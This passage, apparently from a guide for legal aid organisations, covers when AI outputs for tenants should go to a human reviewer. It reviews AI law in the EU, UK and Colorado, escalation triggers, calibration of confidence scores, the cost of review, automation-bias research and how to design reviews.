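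Public chatbots face lighter requirements. The European Commission says that the high-risk category for the justice system does not include chatbots that explain procedures and deadlines on court websites. Tools for the parties and their lawyers are also outside that category. However, the Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026 (Cobalt, 2026). A chatbot for tenants in the EU must generally tell users that they are dealing with an AI.

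Data protection law already covers some screening decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. There are exceptions, but these usually include a right to human intervention. The UK has relaxed its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but people can still ask for human intervention and contest such decisions. Refusing free legal help to people facing eviction very likely affects them significantly. Having a staff member click "confirm" without reading the case probably doesn't count as meaningful human involvement.

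In May 2026, Colorado's legislature replaced the state's 2024 AI Act, which never took effect and would have covered decisions about access to legal services. ZwillGen's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026) confirms that legal services are no longer covered. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) instead imposes duties in areas such as jobs, insurance, residential leases and public benefits. A legal aid organisation that uses AI only to choose its clients therefore has no duties under this law, but one that also uses it to decide who gets public rent assistance might. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay it.

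The new law also affects tenants directly, because it covers landlords who use AI to choose between applicants. If the software materially influences a refusal, the landlord must explain its role within 30 days and, on request, offer a human review to the extent commercially reasonable. A tenant tool for Colorado should include that right in its knowledge base. Chatbots that only give information are exempt if nobody markets or sets them up for use in covered decisions and they have a usage policy that forbids such use.

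Colorado's definition of "meaningful human review" is worth adopting even where it doesn't apply. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and be trained to review it. They must look at the relevant primary evidence that is available, such as an applicant's own words. They must also know the tool's limits and the main factors behind its output, and not simply default to that output. Many organisations that say they have a human in the loop would fail to meet at least one of these requirements.

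| Output | Jurisdiction | Duty | Who must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI draft that a paralegal uses to advise a caller | US states | Binding: competence and reasonable supervision. Advisory: review that depends on the tool and the task | The paralegal, under a lawyer's supervision; no general rule that a lawyer must approve each draft |
| Legal research for a client or a court | US states | Binding: competence and honesty to the court. Advisory in Alaska: verify all AI research | The lawyer who uses it |
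| Legal research for a client or a court | England and Wales | Binding: check it against authoritative sources | Every lawyer who relies on it, including on a colleague's research |
| Public chatbot's answer | US states | Binding: no legal advice without a licence, subject to state exemptions | No one before the tenant sees it; any lawyers involved must supervise the system reasonably |
| Public chatbot's answer | England and Wales | Binding: reasonable care where the operator owes a duty; no licence needed for ordinary housing advice | No specified person |
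| Public chatbot's answer | EU | Binding: make clear that the user is dealing with an AI | No specified person |
| AI-written intake note | US states | Binding: competence, confidentiality and supervision | The lawyer responsible for the case, or staff they supervise |
| Refusal of an applicant | US, with LSC money | Binding: reasonable inquiry into finances and a complaints procedure. Recommended: confirm every denial | The executive director or someone they name, if the applicant complains |
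| Refusal of an applicant | EU | Binding now: limits on solely automated decisions. From 2 December 2027: human oversight, if the tool is high-risk | A person with real influence over the decision |
| Refusal of an applicant | UK | Binding: human intervention on request after a significant automated decision | A person able to reconsider the decision |
| Refusal of an applicant | Colorado | No duty under the 2026 AI law for legal services; lawyers' ordinary duties still apply | No one under that law |

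## Deciding which outputs must go to a person

In most places, the law leaves legal aid organisations and advice charities to decide which AI outputs a person reads before a tenant acts on them. In Caddy's trial, every draft went to a supervisor, but few services have enough supervisors for that. The rest can sort outputs by the harm an error would do, list the warning signs that should send a question to a person, and then check whether the reviews are worth the staff time.

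### Sorting outputs by harm and reversibility

Errors about court cases are often the most harmful. In Thomson Reuters Institute's *When courts meet GenAI* (2026), Angela Tripp of the Legal Services Corporation notes that US court processes are time-sensitive, so a mistake can mean a missed deadline or the wrong document.

Whether anyone can undo an error depends partly on when it is found and whether staff can reach the tenant. A wrong deadline does little damage if staff correct it ten days before the real one, but may be impossible to repair a day after. The operators of a chatbot with anonymous users should therefore treat more possible errors as permanent than the operators of a helpline that has tenants' phone numbers.

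Three levels of review are enough for most services. If an error would only waste some time, as with directions to a repair request form, the tenant can have the answer immediately and staff can audit a sample. If an error could lose the tenant money that they can usually recover, as with how much of a deposit to claim, the tenant can still have the answer immediately unless something else in the conversation raises the risk. If an error could endanger the tenant's home, safety or immigration status, a person should read the answer first, or the tool should give only text that a lawyer has approved. A person should also confirm every refusal of help. A letter to the landlord often needs stricter review than a chat answer on the same subject, because the tenant can't take back an admission once the landlord has it.

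### Choosing triggers

A question about a broken boiler may also mention a court date, so sorting questions by subject isn't enough. The organisation also needs triggers, which are topics, facts or signals that require escalation to a person qualified to handle the question. In a staff-facing tool, the adviser consults a supervisor. A public chatbot must withhold its own answer on that subject and connect the tenant to a person.

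| Kind of trigger | Examples | How the tool can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Domestic violence, disability, immigration status | A model that reads the whole conversation, with a word list as backup |
| Fact | Court date, lockout, notice about to expire | Direct questions, and code that compares dates with today's |
| User signal | Request for a person, confusion, distress | A visible button, and a model that reads the messages |
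| System signal | No source, conflicting sources, low confidence | Code that checks the search results and scores |

No legal aid organisation seems to have published its full list of what must go to a person. HANA's list includes disability and domestic violence, according to Johnson and Columbia University. The students who built the San Bernardino intake prototype also wrote instructions for domestic violence, according to Stanford Legal Design Lab. If a tenant mentions it, the tool should respond with empathy, make sure the tenant is safe, and ask whether they have a restraining order or need emergency help.

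Domestic violence belongs on every list because a legally correct answer can still put someone in danger, for example if an abusive partner reads the tenant's email. Privacy is another reason. Next Step's *Considerations of using AI chatbots for Domestic Violence Support*, from a US support service, explains that advocates at domestic violence centres are not allowed to confirm that they know a client without the client's consent. Chatbots have no such duty, so the tool should offer an advocate's number as soon as the subject comes up, before it asks for details.

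Topics are hard to detect reliably. A keyword list will miss "he broke the door down again", and a tenant who sleeps with an oxygen machine may never use the word "disability". A model will catch more of these but may still miss some. Running both and escalating if either finds something is safest, since a false alarm takes only a few minutes of staff time.

Facts are easier to use as triggers for human review, because the tool can ask for them. It should ask every tenant with a housing problem whether they have received court papers or a notice, when they received them, and whether they can still get into their home. "I don't know" should also trigger review, because a tenant who can't find the date may be closest to missing the deadline. The cut-off for treating an expiring notice as urgent must allow for the organisation's delays. If staff take two days to call back, a notice that expires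 in three days is already urgent.

A tenant who asks for a person should always get one, or at least a place in the queue. Confusion is harder to spot than a request, but a tenant who asks the same question three times in different words probably hasn't understood the answer.

Distress alone is a poor reason to send a message to staff because so many people with legal problems feel it. Legal Futures' *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support* reports that participants in JUSTICE's UK study described being frightened about court and overwhelmed by uncertainty. If every anxious message went to staff, urgent cases would have to wait behind less urgent ones. In most cases the tool can acknowledge the worry and offer to connect the user with a person. LANC (2025), Legal Aid of North Carolina's overview of the LIA chatbot, reports that users often rated LIA's replies to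 messages such as "I'm overwhelmed during my case" highly, but some of those users may still have needed a lawyer.

Messages about self-harm or immediate danger must reach a person every time. The San Bernardino team set a target of 100% for such messages. In the one test that Stanford Legal Design Lab describes, a user wrote about "doing something drastic" and the tool replied that it would notify the team. One success can't show that the tool would meet the target, so an organisation should test it with dozens of such messages, including vague and misspelled ones.

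The simplest system signal is a search that finds no approved source. LIA then answers "I don't know", which LANC accepts may frustrate some users. The reply would be more useful if it also offered to connect the user with a person. When two approved pages give different notice periods, the case should also go to whoever maintains the pages, because the next tenant who asks will run into the same conflict.

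### Using confidence scores

A tool can have its model give a confidence score for each answer and send only the low-scoring answers to a person. This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers scored at 90% are correct. But models often give high scores to wrong answers.

John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three consumer chatbots 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked for a confidence score from 1 to 10 with each verdict. ChatGPT gave a wrong verdict with a score of at least 9 on four of the problems, Perplexity on nine and Meta AI on 19. A service that escalated only answers scored below 9 would have missed all 32 of these errors. The prompt told the chatbots to act as a senior jurist and give a definite verdict, which may have raised their scores. The chatbots were right on only 50% to 70% of the ten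 problems about specific relief, an area of law that India had changed in 2018.

Calibration varies a great deal between models. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, none of them about law, using the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81. Someone who guessed among the four options and always claimed 25% confidence would average 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The best two scored 0.103. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and was one of the newest Google models in the test. All 15 models are now out of date, but the result is a good reason to recheck calibration whenever the model changes.

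An organisation can calibrate the tool's confidence scores itself. Staff grade several hundred of its answers, group them by score and work out what share of each group was correct. If the model scored 200 answers at 90% and 160 were right, the tool should treat that score as 80%. Estimates from small groups are unreliable, since 45 correct answers out of 50 are consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 78% to 97%. Staff should also grade answers on recently changed law separately, because good overall accuracy could hide poor accuracy on those answers.

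A single score for a whole answer is also too coarse, because an answer can contain five correct statements and one wrong deadline. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that splits an answer into claims and scores each one. The score is based on whether the claim recurs when the model answers again and whether the model still confirms it when prompted to check it. After calibration, the scores matched accuracy better on factual questions. The method had trouble with questions built on a false premise, which tenants often ask.

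Disagreement between two models may be a better signal than one model's own score. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) used 5,314 passages from US court opinions, each with five descriptions of what a cited case had decided. For 1,670 passages, no description was correct, and the model should have said so. On the held-out test data, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong description for 18.4% of passages. Demir then accepted its choice only if a much cheaper model, pplx-decider, agreed, and sent the rest to review. Wrong choices fell to 9.4%, while unnecessary reviews, where a correct description was available, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The second model added roughly one unnecessary review for each error it prevented, which would be worthwhile for questions about court deadlines.

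Agreement between models doesn't prove that an answer is right. In one of Demir's examples, all six general language models chose the same wrong description. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, proposes sending an answer to a person when several AI graders disagree about it, but has not yet tested whether their disagreements point to real problems. Weak models also make poor checkers. The four small graders in Dussert's study matched its reference labels only 51.5% to 69.1% of the time, and changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 points.

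Whichever signal an organisation uses, ordinary code should decide when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, left the decision to eight models, on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations, and told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini tended to act on its own once accuracy passed about 53%, while GPT-5-nano tended to escalate until it reached 91%. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted its threshold. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as an escalation, and let it reason for longer, it still made the wrong choice about one time in eight. These models are small and no longer current, but code that compares a calibrated score with a fixed threshold doesn't misapply the threshold in this way.

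### When a review is worth its cost

A person should review an output before use when:

chance of error × catch rate × harm of an error > cost of a review

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer notices and corrects, so the left side is the average harm a review prevents. The right side includes the staff time a review takes and any harm the tenant suffers from waiting.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive a simpler version, in which a tool should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of a person's time ÷ cost of an error). If an error costs 20 times as much as the person's time, the threshold is 95%. Their formula assumes the person is always right. If the person catches only 70% of the tool's errors, the threshold falls to about 93%, because each review is worth less.

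Suppose a tool drafts answers to 1,000 questions and 50 drafts are wrong. A reviewer spends four minutes on each draft they check and catches 70% of the wrong ones. The triggers select 200 drafts for review, including 30 of the 50 wrong ones.

| | Review all 1,000 | Review the 200 that triggers select |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 67 hours | 13 hours |
| Errors caught | 35 | 21 |
| Errors left | 15 | 29 |

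With triggers, reviewers miss nine errors in the drafts they read and never see the 20 in the other 800 drafts. They spend about 38 minutes reviewing for each error they catch. Reading the other 800 drafts would take 53 more hours and catch 14 more errors, at almost four hours each. By the rule, that is worthwhile only if the average error among those drafts does more harm than four hours of staff time could prevent elsewhere. It probably isn't worthwhile if the 20 errors are mostly about repair forms, but it clearly is if they include wrong court deadlines, in which case the organisation should first add triggers that would catch them.

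The comparison also assumes that reviewers catch errors equally well in both cases. Someone who reads 1,000 drafts, 95% of them correct, may grow less careful. If the catch rate for full review fell to 42%, full review would take 53 more hours than reviewing only the triggered drafts and still leave the same number of errors, 29.

### When reviewers run out of time

The rule may call for more reviews than staff can do, in which case they need an order of priority. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank answers by a similar formula:

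review value = risk of error × ease of correction × impact ÷ cost of review

They tested it on 720 answers about company accounts and scientific claims. Half the answers were deliberately wrong, and there was capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value both selected almost only wrong answers. But about 102 of the answers chosen by review value had errors that the available evidence could correct, compared with about 43 of those chosen by risk.

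This ranking has a serious drawback for tenants. It put wrong numbers near the top, which would help with deadlines, but in the breakdown by error type it left unreviewed all 60 answers that overstated how widely a finding applied. A similar error in housing would be giving someone in public housing a rule for private tenants. Weighted by severity, the errors left unreviewed were worse than under ranking by risk alone. The study's scoring also counted no benefit from withholding a wrong answer that nobody could correct, though a tenant is usually better off with a phone number than with a wrong rule. An organisation could use the formula to order routine reviews, but it should keep cases with serious triggers out of the ranking and review them first.

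Each new review also delays the ones behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that the best threshold for sending an answer to an expert depends on the length of the queue, so a tool should accept more of its own answers when experts are busy. The paper's model treats all wrong answers as equally harmful and assumes that experts never make mistakes. A housing service can reasonably release more answers about repairs without review on a busy day, but it shouldn't release a doubtful answer about a court deadline because the queue is long.

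Saketos and colleagues also point out that, in any system of triggers, staff learn whether a draft was right only if someone reviews it, so errors in a category the tool treats as safe can continue unnoticed. Their method treats a category as unreliable until experts have checked enough of its answers. An organisation can do the same with a new topic by reviewing every answer at first, then checking a random sample of those that set off no trigger.

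### What the rule leaves out

The rule requires an estimate of how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. Demir knows of no such estimate for legal research, so the study tried ratios of 1, 5 and 10. At a ratio of 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the passages to a person. A missed eviction deadline is surely more than ten times as bad as four minutes of a paralegal's time, so following the rule will often require more review than an organisation can provide.

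It is easier for staff to work backwards by calculating how harmful an error would have to be to make a review worthwhile, as with the four hours in the example, and asking whether the likely error is worse than that. Even this seems wrong for some harms. Few people would accept that a tenant's safety from a violent partner should depend on a calculation about staff hours, so triggers for danger should apply regardless of the rule.

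The rule can also be unfair. If the organisation measures harm in money, a tenant with a cheap room appears to have less to lose than one with a large flat, though the first may have nowhere else to go. Triggers can work badly for some groups even if they catch most errors overall. A tenant who writes in a second language may describe a lockout in words the tool doesn't recognise, and get an unreviewed answer when a fluent tenant would reach a lawyer. Staff should compare how often the triggers catch errors for tenants using different languages and, where they have the information, for disabled and non-disabled tenants. If the triggers catch errors much less often for one group, the organisation should send more of that group's questions to a person until it has fixed them, even if reviewers could catch more errors by spending that time elsewhere.

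### Handing the tenant to a person

A trigger is useful only if someone responds to it, so one named person on each shift should be responsible for escalated cases. A backup should receive any case that person hasn't opened in time. The targets below are reasonable starting points for a service with a small staff.

| Trigger | Who takes over | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate danger or talk of self-harm | Emergency services or a crisis line, then a trained member of staff | At once |
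| Lockout | The housing lawyer on duty | Within an hour |
| Court papers, or a notice about to expire | A paralegal who can reach a lawyer | The same day |
| Domestic violence without immediate danger, disability or immigration status | A specialist, or a partner organisation that has one | By the next working day |
| Confusion, low confidence, or missing or conflicting sources | An adviser | By the next working day |

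If a case has more than one trigger, the fastest target applies. The person who takes over needs the tenant's own words, the dates, the trigger, any questions the tenant didn't answer and what the tool has already told the tenant. Otherwise the tenant has to start again, and the adviser may miss a wrong answer that needs correcting. If the case involves domestic violence, the tool should also pass on when and how it is safe to contact the tenant.

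The tenant should learn that a person will take over, when to expect contact and what to do in the meantime. The San Bernardino prototype ended with a promise of a call or email within one business day and a hotline number for anyone with an urgent court date. A message for a tenant with court papers could add "Contacting us does not extend your deadline", because the tenant might otherwise reasonably assume that they have done what the court requires. The message should also say that the organisation hasn't yet agreed to represent them.

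Sending outputs to a person is hardest on nights and weekends, when the office is closed and a chatbot is most useful. LANC found that many of its website visitors look for answers outside office hours. *Bailey B., AI Legal Assistant*, the page for the chatbot at Bay Area Legal Services (BALS) in Florida, lists phone hours of 9 a.m. to 4:30 p.m. on weekdays and says non-emergency applications can be made online at any time. A tenant locked out at 6 p.m. on a Friday would wait 63 hours for the phone line to open.

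An organisation without night staff should say in the message that nobody is watching the chat overnight. The tool can give local numbers for emergency shelter and for any public service that deals with illegal lockouts, take the tenant's contact details and put the case at the top of the next morning's queue. If the deadline falls before staff return, the tool should show instructions, approved by a lawyer in advance, for responding to the court without help, because waiting for a call could do more harm than having no tool at all. Several small organisations could share an on-call lawyer for lockouts, since each may have only a few a month.

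Sometimes no lawyer is free even during the day. The tool still shouldn't release the draft it held back, because the reason for escalating still applies. A paralegal can confirm the dates, help the tenant find the right form and explain the approved instructions, within the limits local law sets on advice from non-lawyers. If another organisation has capacity, staff should call it and confirm that it will take the case, since a tenant who gets only a phone number may join another two-hour queue. If nobody can help before the deadline, staff should tell the tenant immediately, so that the tenant can still go to the court's self-help desk or ask the judge for more time. An organisation that regularly reaches this point should stop inviting questions on that subject through its chatbot until it has enough staff to answer the cases the chatbot escalates.

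## Making human review catch errors

Sending a draft to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer notices when it is wrong. At the 70% catch rate used in the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, a reviewer who read 30 wrong drafts would stop 21 of them. In a recent experiment in Los Angeles, benefits caseworkers who saw a wrong chatbot suggestion gave the right answer only about 19% of the time. At that rate, the reviewer would stop about six of the 30.

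### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. In one experiment the review covers, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

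The Los Angeles experiment involved work much closer to advising tenants. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) asked 125 caseworkers from non-profits 45 multiple-choice questions each about California's food benefits. A control group of 31 answered without the chatbot, while the other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion beside every question. The researchers controlled which suggestions were wrong, varying the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%. The table shows how often caseworkers correctly answered the 35 questions for which some of them saw a wrong suggestion.

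| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

Wrong suggestions lowered caseworkers' accuracy most on easy questions, which most caseworkers could have answered correctly on their own. There were only four easy questions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

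The caseworkers also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship. They said they followed about 70% of its suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not change significantly with its quality. Years of experience made little difference to their scores.

Gosciak and colleagues asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, so a reviewer who opens the source should do better than these figures suggest. But a busy reviewer may not open it. Almost 37% of participants failed a test of whether they were reading instructions closely, and caseworkers in both groups spent less time on each question as the assessment went on.

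Well-written AI answers may make the problem worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this as plausible for generative AI but found no study that tested it directly. LSJ, an Australian legal journal, reports on a University of Wollongong study of "verification drift", in which people start out cautious but come to trust the AI's polished answers. The study also found that checking was tiring and sometimes took more time than the AI saved.

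Errors are probably harder to catch when they are rare. If a tool is wrong in 5% of drafts, a reviewer reads 19 good ones for every bad one and gets little practice at spotting mistakes. In the mammogram study, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, so its results may overstate how well a reviewer would catch an error after a week of checking good drafts.

General training in AI doesn't solve this. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, required every doctor to complete a course that included how to evaluate a model's output. The doctors then worked through six cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. Patel, who writes a newsletter on AI in healthcare, reports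 that this group's average diagnostic accuracy was 73.3%, against 84.9% for doctors who got error-free advice. If the errors affected only those three cases, the group's accuracy on them was about 23 points lower.

### Whether a reviewer improves the result

A reviewer can also make a draft worse by changing something that was right. To find out whether review helps overall, researchers compare the tool alone, the person alone and the two together.

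Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that made all three comparisons. They used a standard measure, Hedges' g, which is roughly:

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

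Vaccaro and colleagues cite a study that used the same experimental design for two tasks. People and AI together did worse than the AI alone on one task and better than either alone on the other. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. People scored 81% at identifying birds, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject well are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

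Most of these experiments tested older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappears if only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which uses AI agents to keep a similar analysis up to date, found the same pattern in an almost entirely new set of studies on generative AI, where people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

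The Los Angeles caseworkers fit this pattern. They scored 49% on their own and 76% with a chatbot that was right 96% to 100% of the time. Accepting every suggestion would have raised that 76% by at least 20 points. A trial of 50 doctors, published in 2024, had a similar result. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the doctors scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group.

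A legal aid reviewer needs to know something the tool doesn't. An experienced housing lawyer may know how the local court usually handles cases, and a paralegal on the phone can ask whether the tenant lives in public housing. A trainee who knows neither the law nor the tenant may add little, and may remove a correct exception because it looks odd. As models improve, knowing the facts of the case will probably account for more of a reviewer's value. Average scores count every mistake equally, so a reviewer who introduces errors into three answers about repair forms but corrects one court deadline may still be worth having, even if the average score falls.

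### The Colorado trial

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of a tool for examiners of unemployment benefit claims in Colorado. The examiners often had to send applicants or their former employers further questions. If a worker mentioned unsafe staffing as a reason for quitting, for example, the examiner had to find out whether it met the legal test, much as an intake worker has to find out whether a tenant has received court papers. The tool, which Stanford researchers built with the US and Colorado labour departments, suggested topics and drafted the questions.

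Eight examiners worked on 200 past claims, using the tool in alternate weeks. Each claim was meant to go to four examiners, two with the tool and two without. They produced 788 drafts, which six quality reviewers and senior managers compared in pairs without knowing whether a person or the tool had written them.

All eight examiners rated the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But it cut the average drafting time by only four seconds, which could easily be due to chance, and the quality reviewers showed no significant preference for drafts written with it. Editing took up the time the examiners might have saved.

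The tool looked much better when compared with the questions the office had originally sent. Quality reviewers preferred the tool's unedited drafts in 54% of comparisons and the original questions in 31%. An office that saw only this result and the examiners' ratings might well have bought the tool. However, reviewers also preferred the questions that examiners wrote without the tool during the trial to the originals, by 56% to 26%. These examiners may have been more skilled than average, had more time, or taken more care because they knew they were in a study.

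Human review did improve the tool's drafts in the trial. Examiners sent only 22% of them without changes and almost never threw one out completely, and the quality reviewers strongly preferred the edited drafts to the unedited ones. The tool may also have helped weaker examiners. Two of them said it often found topics they would have missed, and their drafts improved enough to close the gap with their colleagues, though two people are far too few to rely on.

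This trial was small, the agency chose the examiners, and the tool used a small open model from 2024. The trial measured the quality of questions, not whether examiners caught false statements of law. Those errors can be harder to spot and fix than a clumsy question, because a wrong notice period, for example, can look normal.

### Trials with lawyers and law students

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz), the first randomised trial of AI assistance in legal analysis, found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. Later tools did better in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), which compared students using a RAG-based legal tool, OpenAI's o1-preview or no AI. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work, and productivity rose by 50% to 130% on the tasks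 where the gains were statistically significant. The RAG tool did not add hallucinations.

The evidence from legal aid is less rigorous. In Chien and Kim's *Generative AI and Legal Aid* (2025), 91 people tried paid AI tools for up to two months. Of the participants, 90% said they had become more productive and 75% planned to continue. They managed the risk mostly by choosing safer tasks, such as summarising documents, preparing first drafts and translating legal language into plain English. Because everyone had access to the tools, the study can't show how much the tools themselves helped, and the Colorado examiners show that people can like a tool that saves them no time. Chien and Kim randomly chose some participants for extra support, including office hours and examples from colleagues. This group did significantly better on a range of measures, which is reasonable evidence for giving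 staff continuing help as well as access.

A 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota is more relevant to review because it shows what happens when people use AI to change work that is already good. About 100 law students wrote a memo explaining a legal rule from five sources, and half of the students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Gemini group's work was 50% to 70% better than the other group's, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. The Gemini group also did better on a later task without AI, so using it had not stopped them from learning the material.

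Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise a memo with Gemini. Students with weak drafts often improved them, but some with strong drafts made them worse by accepting changes they should have rejected. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, whose author commented on a draft of the study, reports that the researchers advise lawyers not to use AI when they are tired or under artificial time pressure. Reviewers at a busy helpline are often tired and under time pressure.

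No trial appears to have put known errors into answers for tenants and counted how many of the errors housing advisers caught, so an organisation has to measure this itself.

### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people usually can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that training, explanations and the power to override the algorithm don't reliably fix this. The policies then make matters worse, because officials can point to the human reviewer to justify a tool that should not be in use.

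Green also argues that oversight policies move blame from the people who chose the tool to the people who use it. Suppose a charity buys a tool that often gives notice periods from the wrong state, and the contract makes advisers responsible for checking every answer. An adviser with 100 drafts to approve in a day misses one, and a tenant loses their home. The charity disciplines the adviser and keeps the tool. Reviewers often have many cases and a tight schedule, Green said in comments reported by Hindi (2025) in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*

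An organisation can measure and improve human review, as it can any other procedure. The Colorado examiners improved the tool's drafts, and very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as beginners. Since review can work, it would be a mistake to drop it because many versions of it work badly.

Measuring a catch rate is straightforward, but there is much less evidence that a better design raises it. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference on average. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that such experiments may underestimate people, because their designs can prevent participants from learning when to rely on the AI. That is a good reason to give reviewers feedback, but it doesn't show how much they would improve.

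Green's claim about people's abilities is too strong as a general rule, since results vary so much with the task and the reviewer's expertise. But it is a sound default, and an organisation shouldn't treat human review as a reason to think a tool is safe until it has tested its reviewers. Green doesn't reject all human review, but he wants agencies to produce evidence that it works before they adopt an algorithm, and to keep monitoring it afterwards.

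The experiments don't test his point about blame, but it applies even to good reviewers. If a reviewer catches 80% of errors, the organisation knows in advance that one in five will get through. Managers who accept that rate and set the workload should take responsibility for those errors, unless the reviewer was careless.

### Designing the review

**Reviewers should see the source passage before the draft.** A reviewer who first reads "The landlord must return the deposit within 21 days" is more likely to notice that the draft says 30. People defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on AI in medical education. Nava Labs' *Assistive Chatbot*, built for caseworkers like those in the Los Angeles study, shows direct quotations from its sources with each answer. The Department for Education assistant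 that dxw tested also pointed experts to its sources and left the decision to them.

Gosciak and colleagues recommend word-for-word quotations but have not yet shown that quotations make caseworkers more accurate. Nobody seems to have tested showing the passage first. The passage should come straight from the source. A model's explanation of its own answer is less useful, since it may repeat the same mistake and sometimes makes people trust a wrong answer more. Reviewers also need a link to the whole page, because an exception may be in a paragraph the search missed.

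**Reviewers should answer hard cases before seeing the tool's answer.** Someone who has already worked out a court deadline from the tenant's papers can't just accept the tool's date by default. Green discusses designs of this kind. The Los Angeles results suggest that they will help most where the reviewer would probably get the answer right alone. They will help less on questions beyond the reviewer's knowledge, since caseworkers got only 22% of the hard questions right without help. Those questions should go to a specialist. Answering first takes about as long as working without the tool, so it makes sense mainly for deadlines, lockouts and other questions where a tenant could lose their home because of an error.

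**Reviewers should have to give a reason for approving a draft.** A click alone doesn't show that they read it. For a deadline, the reviewer could select the sentence that supports it and enter the event it runs from, such as the day the tenant received the papers. This would make it harder to approve a draft without reading it, and would give a later auditor something to check. None of these experiments tested this, so the case for it rests mostly on common sense. A free-text box would probably work less well, because tired reviewers will soon start entering stock phrases such as "looks fine".

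Limiting the number of drafts gives reviewers time to check the sources. At four minutes a draft, a reviewer can check 15 an hour. A target of 30 would leave two minutes for each, and the reviewer would probably skip the sources to meet it. No study gives a safe daily limit for legal drafts, but an organisation can look for its own by comparing the share of errors reviewers catch at the start and end of a shift. If the share falls, it can reduce the load.

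**Reviewers need the authority to reject drafts.** A paralegal who spots an error but needs a manager's permission to stop the answer may let it through when busy. Rejecting a draft should take no more effort than approving it, and the extra time should not count against the reviewer. But authority alone isn't enough. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial were free to ignore ChatGPT, and its errors still misled them.

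**Training should focus on the mistakes reviewers miss.** A general course on AI did not protect those doctors. Reviewers probably learn more when, within a few days of approving a draft that contains an error, they see it next to the passage that contradicts it. This support has to continue after launch. Use of the chatbot for Los Angeles caseworkers tended to decline during its 14-week live pilot, and Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* concludes that successful adoption needs continuing help from the organisation.

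*AutoAnalysis* found better results where people and AI divided the work. In Vaccaro and colleagues' older set of experiments, only three had assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance. A housing service could try dividing the work by having the tool find the rule and draft the explanation, while a person establishes the facts and calculates every date.

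### Measuring the catch rate

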